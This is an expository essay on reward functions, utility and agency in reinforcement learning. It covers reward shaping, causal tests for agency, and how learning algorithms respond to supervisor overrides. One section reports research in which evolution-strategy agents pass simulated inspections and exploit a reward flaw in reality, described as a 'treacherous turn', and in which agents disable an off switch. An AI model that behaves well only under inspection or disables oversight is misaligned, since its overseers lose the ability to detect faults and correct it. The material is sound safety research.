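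Limits on averages conflict with the independence axiom. Suppose the householder wants as much cleaning as possible with average noise no higher than 1. Plan A cleans 1 unit and makes 1 unit of noise, while plan B cleans 3 and makes 2, so only A is allowed. Suppose each plan is then replaced with a coin toss between that plan and idling, which does no cleaning and makes no noise. The mixture with B cleans 1.5 units on average and stays within the limit, with an average noise of 1, so it is better than the mixture with A, which cleans only 0.5. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies the use of several rewards at once, which lets a designer express more tasks, but Bowling and colleagues note that this means giving up at least one axiom.

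Skalse and Abate consider a risk-averse agent that prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Decision theory can represent this preference if utility is, for example, the square root of total reward. The certain 5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66. But if the agent has already received 100, the certain 5 gives √105, about 10.25, while the gamble averages about 10.27, so the agent prefers the gamble. Its choice now depends on past rewards, which a Markov reward ignores. Skalse and Abate prove that no increasing function of the return is itself the return of some Markov reward, unless the function only rescales and shifts the return.

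These preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and violate only the temporal condition. As with the mops, adding the missing information to the state would help, here a running total. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead develops a utility theory in which attitudes to time and risk can depend on the full history. Neither approach helps with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers violate independence, because no expected utility fits those answers.

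Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which concern what an agent could have done as well as what it did. They prove that Markov rewards typically can't express these tasks either. One example is the instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting point. A robot that never tries to return might produce the same record whether or not a door had locked behind it.

### Moving the reward without changing the ranking

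Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer has many to choose from, and some are much easier to learn from. Abel, Dabney and colleagues distinguish two roles for reward, defining the task and leaving "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it, and their theorems cover only the first.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add bread crumbs without changing the task. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

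γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. This is potential-based shaping.

One example is a chain of three states (start, middle and goal) with potentials of 0, 1 and 0, γ = 0.9, and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| middle to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

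The return from the start is 0.9 both before shaping (0 + 0.9 × 1) and after it (0.9 + 0.9 × 0). But shaping moves all the feedback to the first step, where a learner that updates after every step can use it immediately.

The potentials cancel in the same way on any route, because each one is added when the agent arrives in a state and subtracted when it leaves. If final states have potential 0, the total change in the return is −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For the policy gradient, the potential acts as a baseline, because it lowers the return from each state by an amount that doesn't depend on the action.

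A bonus that isn't based on potentials can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer gives 1 for every arrival in the middle state, and the agent can walk back to the start. Going to the goal now has a return of 1.9, while walking back and forth endlessly has a return of about 5.3. With the potentials above, the walk back gives a bonus of −1, which after discounting cancels the 0.9 from the step before, so the loop adds nothing to the return. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment.

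Shaping is consistent with the theorem that rewards are unique up to scale. The theorem applies when the reward has to match preferences over all finite histories, including one that stops in the middle state. Shaping changes that history's utility from 0 to 0.9, but this doesn't affect a ranking of policies that all run from the start to the goal, because none of them stops in the middle state.

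### The best reward for a limited learner

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated the designer's objective from the reward. They compared reward functions by how well a given learner met the designer's objective when using each one. The best reward for a learner with limited time or ability could differ from that objective.

Suppose the householder values a polished floor at 10 and a swept floor at 1. Polishing takes thousands of attempts to learn, and the robot has time for a few hundred. If the householder uses those values as rewards, the robot may spend all its attempts on polishing and learn neither job. A reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for polishing would leave a cleaner house. This reward ranks the two floors in the opposite order from the householder, so it isn't a shaped version of the householder's utility. It serves the householder better only because the robot's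 ability to learn is limited. A robot that could find the best policy for any reward should be given the householder's own values as rewards.

### Are reward and utility different types of object?

Alex Turner claims that reward and utility are different types of object. He says that reward reinforces some of the computations inside a network rather than ranking outcomes, and that designers should choose it for the policy it will produce. He offers reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards represent what someone ultimately wants.

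Potential-based shaping is weak evidence for Turner's claim. The reward of 0.9 for reaching the middle state doesn't mean that the designer values that state, but the next step cancels that reward. Shaping shows that the ranking by total return can express preferences even if individual rewards don't. The polishing example supports Turner better, since even the ranking by return differs from the designer's there.

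The reply to Turner is that the theorem of Bowling and colleagues works in both directions. Any Markov reward function, together with a discount between 0 and 1, defines a utility for every finite history, and the resulting preferences satisfy all five conditions. Skalse and Abate call two reward functions equivalent if they rank all policies in the same way. A reward function then fixes a utility up to this equivalence, which covers rescaled and shaped versions of the same reward. The "different type" claim is too strong if it means that a reward function mathematically cannot define a utility. It is much more plausible as a claim about the role of reward in training.

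The two readings explain different facts. Suppose the designer offers a reward of a million for an action that the robot never tries. Read as a utility, this reward puts the action at the top of the ranking, but it never enters a policy-gradient update. The utility reading explains, before any training takes place, why no reward can express the rule about the mops and why a careless bonus makes walking in circles the best policy. Turner's reading explains why equivalent rewards can train a network at very different speeds, and why adding 10 to both of the robot's rewards could leave it stuck on the worse action.

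Neither reading determines whose utility the reward function defines. Bowling and colleagues allow the preferences to belong to a designer, who may observe things the learning agent can't and who passes on only the reward. The householder could have such preferences even if the robot had none. Attributing them to the training process requires a separate argument about what the process does when its choices can affect the reward.

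## The training process modelled as an agent

To model training as an agent, we move the square in the robot's diagram from the action to θ. The decision-maker then chooses a policy, the policy acts, and the resulting reward is the decision-maker's utility. Anyone can draw this diagram, so it is not by itself evidence that training works like a decision-maker.

### The diagram with θ in the square

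The robot's action is now a circle with two arrows into it, one from θ and one from the initial state of the room, because the policy's output depends on that state. No dotted arrow enters the square because the algorithm must choose one θ before the robot encounters any particular room.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact definitions. A diagram becomes a full model once every node has a set of possible values and every node except the decisions has a probability for each value, given the nodes with arrows into it. The decision-maker supplies the probabilities for the decisions. The value of a decision is the expected sum of the diamonds. If each step has one diamond, containing that step's discounted reward, the value of θ is the expected return J(θ), and the optimal decision is the θ that maximises it.

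The diagram also makes a causal claim, which is that θ affects the reward only through the robot's actions. The derivation of the policy gradient relied on the same claim when it kept the reward for each action fixed while θ varied. Suppose instead that the householder checks the robot's settings and leaves more mess the more reliably it tidies. Let p be the probability that the robot tidies, and let tidying earn 1 − 0.8p and idling 0. Then

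J = p × (1 − 0.8p)

which peaks at p = 0.625, with a value of about 0.31. The average update is still the reward for tidying multiplied by the slope of p, and this is always positive. Training therefore pushes p past the peak and on towards 1, where J is only 0.2. The drawing fits training only where θ has no such side route to the reward.

Even then, nothing shows that θ belongs in a square. A modeller could draw it as a circle, with a probability for each value at which training might end, and the result would still be a valid causal graph. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note that a graph without squares can represent what Dennett called the physical stance, and a diagram with squares his intentional stance. Choosing between the two on more than convenience requires an observable difference between a system that makes decisions and one that doesn't.

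### A test for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

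Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed a formal definition in which a system is an agent if an objective function compactly describes its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a system with a single yes-or-no choice, like the robot, has behaviour too short to compress. They also object that the definition depends only on what a system does, so it may count the rock as an agent. Their own test is based on what a system would do under changed conditions, which requires experiments, or at least thought experiments.

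### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability g = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

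gq + (1 − g)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it goes left, with probability

g(1 − q) + (1 − g)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

If the cheese has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, the mouse should go right. The difference in expected utility between the two options is (2g − 1)(2q − 1), so the better choice reverses whenever g or q crosses one half.

| Position follows choice (g) | Cheese on the right (q) | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Better choice |
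|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

An ordinary influence diagram of this example has a square for the choice, a circle for the mouse's position and a diamond for the cheese. It has no nodes for g and q, which describe how one variable depends on another. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every ordinary variable a mechanism node, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the position is g, the mechanism of the cheese is q, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Arrows can run between mechanism nodes, and if the mouse always makes the better choice in the table, there are arrows from both g and q to its decision rule.

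Changing a mechanism differs from changing an ordinary variable because the mouse can learn about the change to the mechanism. Suppose the mouse runs the course many times and adapts only between runs. If the cheese moves to the left permanently, q changes and the mouse eventually starts going left. If the cheese moves left for a single run, after the mouse has settled into its habits, the mouse still goes right.

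### From interventions to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues turn the test into algorithms. To find the arrows, they take each ordered pair of variables W and V, including mechanism variables, and hold all the other variables fixed by intervention. They then change W and draw an arrow from W to V if the distribution of V ever changes.

These arrows show that the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but not which things it is after and which are only useful to it. Its position, for example, matters only because of the cheese. The algorithm separates the two by cutting links with structural interventions, which replace a variable's mechanism with one that ignores the variable's causes. A keeper makes a structural intervention on the mouse's position by tossing a coin and carrying the mouse left or right, whatever it chose. The keeper has to do this every time so that the mouse can learn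 it is happening.

An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- The mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W after structural interventions have stopped W from affecting anything.
- The mechanism of V no longer responds to the mechanism of W after structural interventions have stopped V from affecting anything.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule is terminal because getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram that could be cut. If the keeper is tossing coins, the choice has no effect on the mouse's chance of cheese, so the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The arrow from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse stops responding to the ice once it gets cheese at random wherever it lands.

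A further algorithm uses the terminal edges to construct the ordinary diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism and a utility if one leaves it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm recovers the square, the circle and the diamond. For a chain of three variables whose mechanisms don't adapt, it correctly finds no agents.

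### Retraining the robot

The ordinary variables in the robot's case are the action, the floor and the reward. Their mechanisms are the policy, the effect of each action on the floor, and the scoring rule. The experimenter changes a mechanism, reruns the training from the start and looks at the resulting policy.

This diagram puts θ in a mechanism node and returns the square to the action. Kenton and colleagues recommend it over drawing the policy as a square, a practice that has caused confusion. In a study of agents whose commands a human can override, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt drew the policy as a decision, with an arrow into it from the override. This makes it look as if the agent can tell in advance when an override will happen. With mechanism nodes, the policy can respond to how overrides generally work, while each action depends only on what the agent observes at the time. When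 applied to training, both diagrams describe the same choice of θ.

| Change, in force throughout | Policy after retraining | Policy frozen at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | mostly tidies | tidies 88% of the time |
| a dirty floor earns 1 and a clean floor 0 | mostly idles | tidies 88% of the time |
| tidying spreads dirt, and a cleaner comes whenever the robot idles | mostly idles | tidies 88% of the time |
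| as in the row above, but every floor earns 0 | stays where training began | tidies 88% of the time |

Reversing either the scoring rule or the effect of tidying changes the policy that training produces, so both mechanisms have arrows to the policy. Only the arrow from the scoring rule is terminal. If every floor earns 0, θ never changes, whatever tidying does to the floor, because training responds to the floor only through its effect on the reward. The algorithm therefore labels the action a decision, the floor a chance variable and the reward a utility, even if the householder who set up the training cares only about floors.

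So the training process passes the test, with reward as its utility variable. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same for reinforcement learning as a whole, but add that the learned policy in general is not an agent, because after training it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. In the right-hand column of the table, the frozen policy doesn't respond to anything, so the algorithm would draw no arrows into it. The qualifier "in general" matters because some frozen policies do adjust to what they observe during a conversation.

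They treat the thermostat in the same way. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't change its behaviour, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process pass when taken together. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

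### How many updates become one decision

A training run can make thousands of updates, but the diagram has a single decision. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* explains how to get from the many updates to the single decision. It uses a bandit, a task in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward for each choice. The robot's task is a bandit with two options.

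The modeller starts with two rounds, with policies θ₁ and θ₂, actions a₁ and a₂, and rewards r₁ and r₂. The scoring rule affects r₁, and the update uses a₁ and r₁ to produce θ₂. The modeller then leaves a₁ and r₁ out of the diagram, so the scoring rule's effect on θ₂ through r₁ becomes a direct arrow between two mechanisms. The modeller then merges θ₁ with θ₂, and the scoring rule in the first round with the scoring rule in the second. Intervening on a merged node means changing it in both rounds, and observing it means looking at the second round only.

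One policy, one action and one reward remain, with an arrow from the scoring rule to the policy. This arrow is terminal because r₂ affects nothing else in the diagram. Repeating the procedure reduces a run of any length to the same form.

The merging is necessary because the drawing otherwise has an arrow from an ordinary variable, r₁, to a mechanism, θ₂. The formalism forbids this, and the discovery algorithm would return an error. The procedure also separates reward as utility from reward as reinforcement. The diamond represents utility and contains r₂, which comes after the last update and changes no parameters. The reward that did change the parameters, r₁, is now part of the arrow between the mechanisms, which represents reinforcement.

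### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the true diagram of a system under five assumptions:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions affect its utilities, and no two agents share a connected group of decisions and utilities.
2. Whatever the mechanisms are, every agent plays a best response, which means that in every situation its decision rule maximises its expected utility given what the others do.
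3. Each agent breaks ties between equally good decision rules in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The assumption about groups fails when a human and a robot work towards the same utility, because the algorithm then merges them into one agent. It also fails when an agent's action doesn't affect its own utility but its decision rule does, because someone responds to the rule. The householder who reads the robot's settings is partly an example of this. The best-response assumption, as Kenton and colleagues use it, excludes agents that exploit such influence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the same kind of graph to distinguish decision theories, and notes that agents with different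 decision theories will face different incentives.

The best-response assumption is the hardest one for a training process to meet. The robot's best response is to tidy every time, but no finite θ gives p = 1, so no finite training run reaches it even in this trivial task. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, for almost all single-decision problems of a certain kind, anyone who knew the optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions could work out the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the utility. A system that always played a best response without retraining would therefore have to contain this information in some form. A training process needs to contain less of it, since each rerun can draw the information from the altered environment.

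Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions than the full guarantee requires, under which the algorithm still finds an agent's decision but may also label other things as decisions. The diagram must include the utility, or a variable on the path to it, that matters enough to shape the policy. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the optimal policy and to which the actual policy can respond. A run that ends at p = 0.88 under one scoring rule and p = 0.12 under the reverse meets these conditions without being optimal under either. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the reward steers the training process, but much weaker evidence that the process maximises it.

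Real algorithms can also violate the rule about ties. Suppose a cleaner leaves the floor clean whatever the robot does, and the robot is trained using REINFORCE without a baseline. If a clean floor earns 0, θ never changes. If it earns 10, each update makes the latest action more likely, and the robot tends to get stuck on one action or the other, much as it did when both rewards had ten extra points. The policy therefore responds to the scoring rule even though the action affects nothing, so the algorithm would withdraw the terminal edge and the training process would fail the test. With a baseline of 10, all the updates are zero and the policy no longer responds in this way. Whether a training process counts as an agent can thus depend on a detail that the idealised diagram leaves out.

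The remaining two assumptions are milder. The one about terminal edges is a weak form of a common principle in causal modelling, that mechanisms do not respond to each other. For example, the law relating altitude to air temperature stays the same in a country with higher mountains. Agents are an exception to this principle, and under the assumption they are the only exception of this kind. The other assumption concerns the experimenter's powers. The designer of a simulated task can change both the scoring rule and the physics at will, but with real floors or real users, the designer has full control only over the scoring rule.

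### A model with no learning in it

In the diagram, changing the scoring rule changes the policy immediately. The diagram omits the updates, the failed attempts and the order in which the learner met different situations. Kenton and colleagues handle this by stipulating that a mechanism is measured only after learning has converged, and they concede that a perfectly precise measurement would take infinitely many rounds.

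*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Tom Everitt co-supervised, restores the learning process to the model by allowing update edges. These are arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms, so an action and its reward can affect the policy at the next step. The thesis then uses this step-by-step model to derive a "temporally abstracted model" of the system after the policy has stopped changing. For the bandit, this is the same small diagram that Kenton and colleagues obtained by merging.

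One of its examples shows a limit of the shortcut. A learner faces two situations, with a separate probability of acting in each. After every outcome it raises or lowers the relevant probability by 0.05, and it stops adjusting that probability once it reaches 0 or 1. Ånestrand assumes that the learner normally ends with the best action in both situations, ignoring a small chance of error. But under some settings the best action in either situation leads straight back to the same situation. The learner then learns the best action in whichever situation it settles in first and never sees the other again, so its response to the other stays only partly learned. The final policy therefore depends on the history of the run as well as on the scoring rule, and it isn't a best response in every situation.

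In the framework that Ånestrand builds on, best response is only one possible "rationality relation", a rule for which policies are possible given the other mechanisms. A modeller could replace it with a rule that allows whatever policies a particular learning algorithm can converge to. That would suit reinforcement learning better, but the modeller would have to work out what those policies are. Ånestrand's thesis has no general method for showing that learning converges, and Ånestrand warns that a mechanism may settle without having optimised anything. Such a system has a temporally abstracted model, but the model contains no agent. Ånestrand also argues that the model can still be informative when a policy keeps changing slowly, but the argument is qualitative and the thesis contains no experiments.

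In *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*, Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024) study a related problem, in which causal arrows appear or vanish because of what agents do or because the system passes a tipping point.

### Who picks the variables

The algorithms take a list of variables as given, and different lists produce different agents. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds the thermometer from it, and the reading is correct or incorrect. If the list includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision, the correctness of the reading is a utility, and the thermometer is a chance variable. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if the reading is left out. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and say that decisions and utilities make sense only relative to a frame. *Agency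 Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a similar position on philosophical grounds, arguing that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame.

The same applies to the robot's reward. A modeller who left the reward out would find that training responds to the floor for its own sake, and would label the clean floor the utility. Adding the reward and cutting its link to the floor corrects this. But if someone then added a variable beyond the reward, such as a transformed reward that the algorithm uses in its place, the reward would turn out to be a means to something else. These results don't contradict each other, because the more detailed drawing includes a distinction that the coarser one leaves out. However, "the utility is the reward" is true only of drawings in which the reward is the last relevant variable.

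The number of agents can also change with the level of detail. When the learning algorithm trains a separate network to predict reward, a detailed diagram has two agents and a coarse one has only one. In the comments on the AI Alignment Forum summary of *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), Zachary Kenton said he expected the presence or absence of agency to stay the same when the level of detail changes, although he had no results to prove it.

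Ryan Carey, who has co-written papers on influence diagrams with Everitt, raised a harder version of the problem in the same discussion. Applying the test requires someone to list the variables and then divide them into ordinary variables and mechanisms. For an animal, this would mean deciding whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and Carey doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. He thinks the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it. Everitt replied that the appendix on repeated games gives a natural division, in which one starts with the ordinary variables of a repeated game and derives the mechanisms from them.

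His reply works well for reinforcement learning, because actions and rewards are new in each episode while the parameters and the scoring rule carry over. The reply works less well for people. A critique posted under *Discovering Agents* on the website GreaterWrong argues that people can change their policy within a single interaction, in response to a single event, and that others can anticipate this. The line between an ordinary variable and a mechanism is then much less clear.

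### Counting the creator as part of the agent

Another objection in the same critique is that most readers think of agents as physical objects, and a system plus the process that created it is a strange sort of object. Everitt doesn't dispute this. In his view, people who had evolved in other surroundings would have different spinal reflexes, so even this automatic response reflects "an agentic decision by evolution". The reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He contrasts this with "proper agents", including humans, which can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved. He said his thoughts on proper agents were only half developed.

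The objection is weaker against training than against evolution. A training process is a computer program with a definite beginning and end, and anyone with the code and enough computing power can run it again under another scoring rule. Everitt says that the test is valuable even where nobody can carry it out, because an experiment that is possible in principle makes the assumptions behind a diagram explicit. The test can be carried out on the robot, but it would be slow because three ordinary variables and their mechanisms make 30 ordered pairs, and the algorithm as written tries every setting of the other four variables for each pair. For a large language model, each altered scoring rule would require another training run.

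When the mouse adapts, the same mouse goes right one month and left the next, whereas retraining the robot involves two separate runs with two sets of parameters, and neither run adapts to the change. The training program adapts only in the sense that it would have produced a different policy under different conditions. That meets the definition, which is about what would happen, but it makes the training process an agent in a weaker sense than the mouse.

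Once the creation process counts, it is also hard to say where that process ends. If the householder found that the robot was earning its reward by sweeping dirt under the rug, they would change the scoring rule for the next training run. A drawing that included the householder would have another decision, the choice of scoring rule, and another utility, a house that is actually clean. The training process has reward as its utility only while the scoring rule is held fixed, whereas the larger household project responds to whether the house is clean.

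## How the learning algorithm changes what is being optimised

What training optimises can depend on the learning algorithm, even when the scoring rule is fixed. Two algorithms trained on the same task with the same rewards can settle on different policies because they have different built-in assumptions about how choices lead to rewards. A diagram that describes one algorithm correctly may therefore not describe the other.

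### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study tasks in which the action that takes place may differ from the one the policy picked. A supervisor may override a car that is about to leave the road, or a worn motor may fail to carry out a robot's command. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function to an ordinary Markov decision process:

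P_A(a | π, s)

In an ordinary process, the probability that action a takes place in state s under policy π equals π(a | s), the policy's own probability for a. In a modified process, this probability can depend on the whole policy, including what the policy would do in other states. The model therefore covers a supervisor who inspects a network's internal activations and lets the network act only if the activations look acceptable.

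The algorithm sets the chosen policy π, but the actions follow the executed policy,

π_exec(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s)

and the optimal π is the one with the highest expected return when all actions come from π_exec. In an ordinary process, several different equations have the optimal policy as their solution, so a designer can use whichever is easiest to solve. Langlois and Everitt show that these equations come apart once something can modify the actions.

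### Four objectives

Black-box policy search uses only the policies it tries and the total rewards they earn. Evolution strategies, for example, try many slightly different settings of θ and move towards the ones that earned more. The objective is to find the π with the largest

J̃(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

in the process as it really runs, modifications included. Proposition 1 says that π meets this objective if and only if it is optimal for the modified process, which follows directly from the definition of "optimal". The drawback is that such a search ignores everything known about the structure of the task, and usually needs far more data as a result.

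Q-learning keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It looks for a solution to the Bellman optimality equations,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

π(s) = the action a with the largest Q(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Proposition 2 says that Q and π solve these equations on the modified process if and only if they are the optimal values and an optimal policy for the *unmodified* process. The proof is short, since P_A doesn't appear in the equations. In practice, Q-learning credits each reward to the action that took place. If a supervisor turns a forbidden action into an emergency stop, the penalty lowers the estimate for stopping, and the estimate for the forbidden action stays high.

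Sarsa, whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action. In a modified process, "the next action" is ambiguous. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the chosen policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π(s′)

By Proposition 3, if π also always picks the action with the largest Q, the solutions are again the optimal values and policies for the unmodified process. Virtual Sarsa, like Q-learning, therefore does not account for the modification.

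Empirical Sarsa uses the action that really takes place next, so it draws a′ from P_A(a′ | π, s′). Proposition 4 says that for any fixed π, the resulting values are those of the executed policy in the unmodified process, or in symbols

Q = Q_{M, π_exec}

where M is the unmodified process. These are the true expected returns if action a takes place now and the modifications apply from the next step onwards. But the policy then picks the action with the largest value as though that action were certain to take place. It allows for later modifications and overlooks the present one.

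This mixture can be inconsistent. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state and three actions, where γ = 0.9. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and returns to the same state. If the policy picks action 3 with certainty, the environment executes action 2 instead. If the policy never picks action 2 and picks action 3 with probability below 1, the value of action 3 is higher than action 1's value of 2, so the policy should always pick action 3. Once it does, the value of action 3 drops to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and action 1 is better. No policy is the best response to its own values, so empirical Sarsa's objective has no solution here.

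Langlois and Everitt also prove that, with a lookup table, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values of the unmodified process, and empirical Sarsa converges to its solution if one exists. The proofs require every action to take place infinitely often in every state. Adding random exploration doesn't guarantee this, because a supervisor may block the exploratory actions too.

### One reward, three policies

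In their main experiment, the agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other place. In either place, it can complete the task honestly, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort for a reward of −3. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent reaches reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, forces the agent to abort the real task.

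The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, for ten million steps per run, and each algorithm reached the same policy every time. The expected rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
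| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

Choosing reality and working honestly in both places would earn 1.8. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa started with this honest behaviour because of how they broke ties between equal estimates, then moved to policies that earned less. Q-learning's estimate of the real exploit's value stayed at 3. Random exploration during training made the policy pass about 7% of the simulated tests, and each time it passed, it could exploit the flaw and collect the full reward.

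The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more data, but it found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this behaviour to a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until its supervisors trust it. They argue that Q-learning's policy is preferable, even though it gets much less reward, because it exploits the flaw openly, which alerts the supervisor to the faulty reward.

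"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" describes two ways a policy can evade modification. It can steer towards states with less oversight, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can change what it does at the moment of inspection. Evolution strategies have an incentive to do both, empirical Sarsa only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa neither. These incentives come from the diagram of what each algorithm optimises, which may differ from the diagram of the process that generated its data. The two diagrams are the same for an evolution strategy, but in Q-learning's diagram the policy determines the action directly, without modification.

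The same insensitivity to modification is a disadvantage when the modification damages the agent. In two grid-world tasks adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, but they also drank whisky, which earned a small reward but then made 90% of their moves random. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky and disabled the switch. Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently using, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation, because it learns about its current policy and still behaves like Q-learning.

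A designer can get the better behaviour in both tasks by changing which action the algorithm records. If it records the move the policy picked instead of the random move the agent made, the drunkenness becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification depends on nothing in the policy except its action probabilities in the current state.

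These results limit how far the previous section's test for agency applies to real algorithms. In their diagram of the modified process, Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from the way overrides work to the agent's decision rule, because ignoring the overrides would generally be suboptimal. That arrow is correct for the evolution strategy. Q-learning still responds to changes in the scoring rule, but it converges to the same policy however the supervisor intervenes, so its diagram should not include the arrow.

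Policy-gradient methods don't fit any of the four objectives. In an appendix, Langlois and Everitt test REINFORCE on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the environment tends to execute whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa settled on the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE ended with probabilities of about 0.51, 0.49 and 0 for the three actions, and its expected reward of −0.54 was the lowest. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work. One reason for the poor result is probably that REINFORCE multiplies the reward by ∇log π(a), although the environment executes a with probability P_A(a | π, s).

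### An actor and its critic

Many reinforcement learning systems have two learning parts. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor chooses actions using those predictions. Kenton and colleagues model a version with a single decision. The critic outputs a list of predictions Q, the actor picks an action A, the action affects a state S, and the state determines the reward R. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, Y = Q(A), and the critic's utility is

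W = −(R − Y)²

which is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in 2019 that an apparently reasonable diagram of this system leads to a wrong conclusion. The diagram has one agent, the critic, whose decision is Q and whose utility is W. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could gain utility by influencing that variable. This requires the variable to be on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. Neither the state nor the reward is on such a path in the one-agent diagram. The diagram therefore implies that the system has no incentive to influence either one, even though the purpose of training is to make it take actions that lead to high reward.

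The algorithms from *Discovering Agents* give a different diagram, with two agents, the actor and the critic. Suppose the critic predicts 1 for tidying and 0 for idling, and the robot's brush then breaks so that tidying spreads dirt. If the predictions stay fixed, the actor continues to tidy, since its utility depends only on them. If the critic can learn, its prediction for tidying drops and the actor's choice may change. The diagram therefore has a direct arrow from the effect of actions on the floor to the critic's rule, but not to the actor's rule. That effect influences the actor's rule only through the critic, and the critic can affect the floor only through the actor.

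The two-agent diagram explains the error but does not replace the incentive analysis, which works only for single agents. Kenton and colleagues say that a suitable concept for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic. In the meantime, one can leave the critic out of the diagram, so that the actor's decision affects the state and the state determines the reward. This coarser diagram correctly shows an incentive to influence both the state and the reward. A commenter critiquing *Discovering Agents* prefers a single agent even at the detailed level, with the critic's predictions as part of the mechanism behind the actor's decision.

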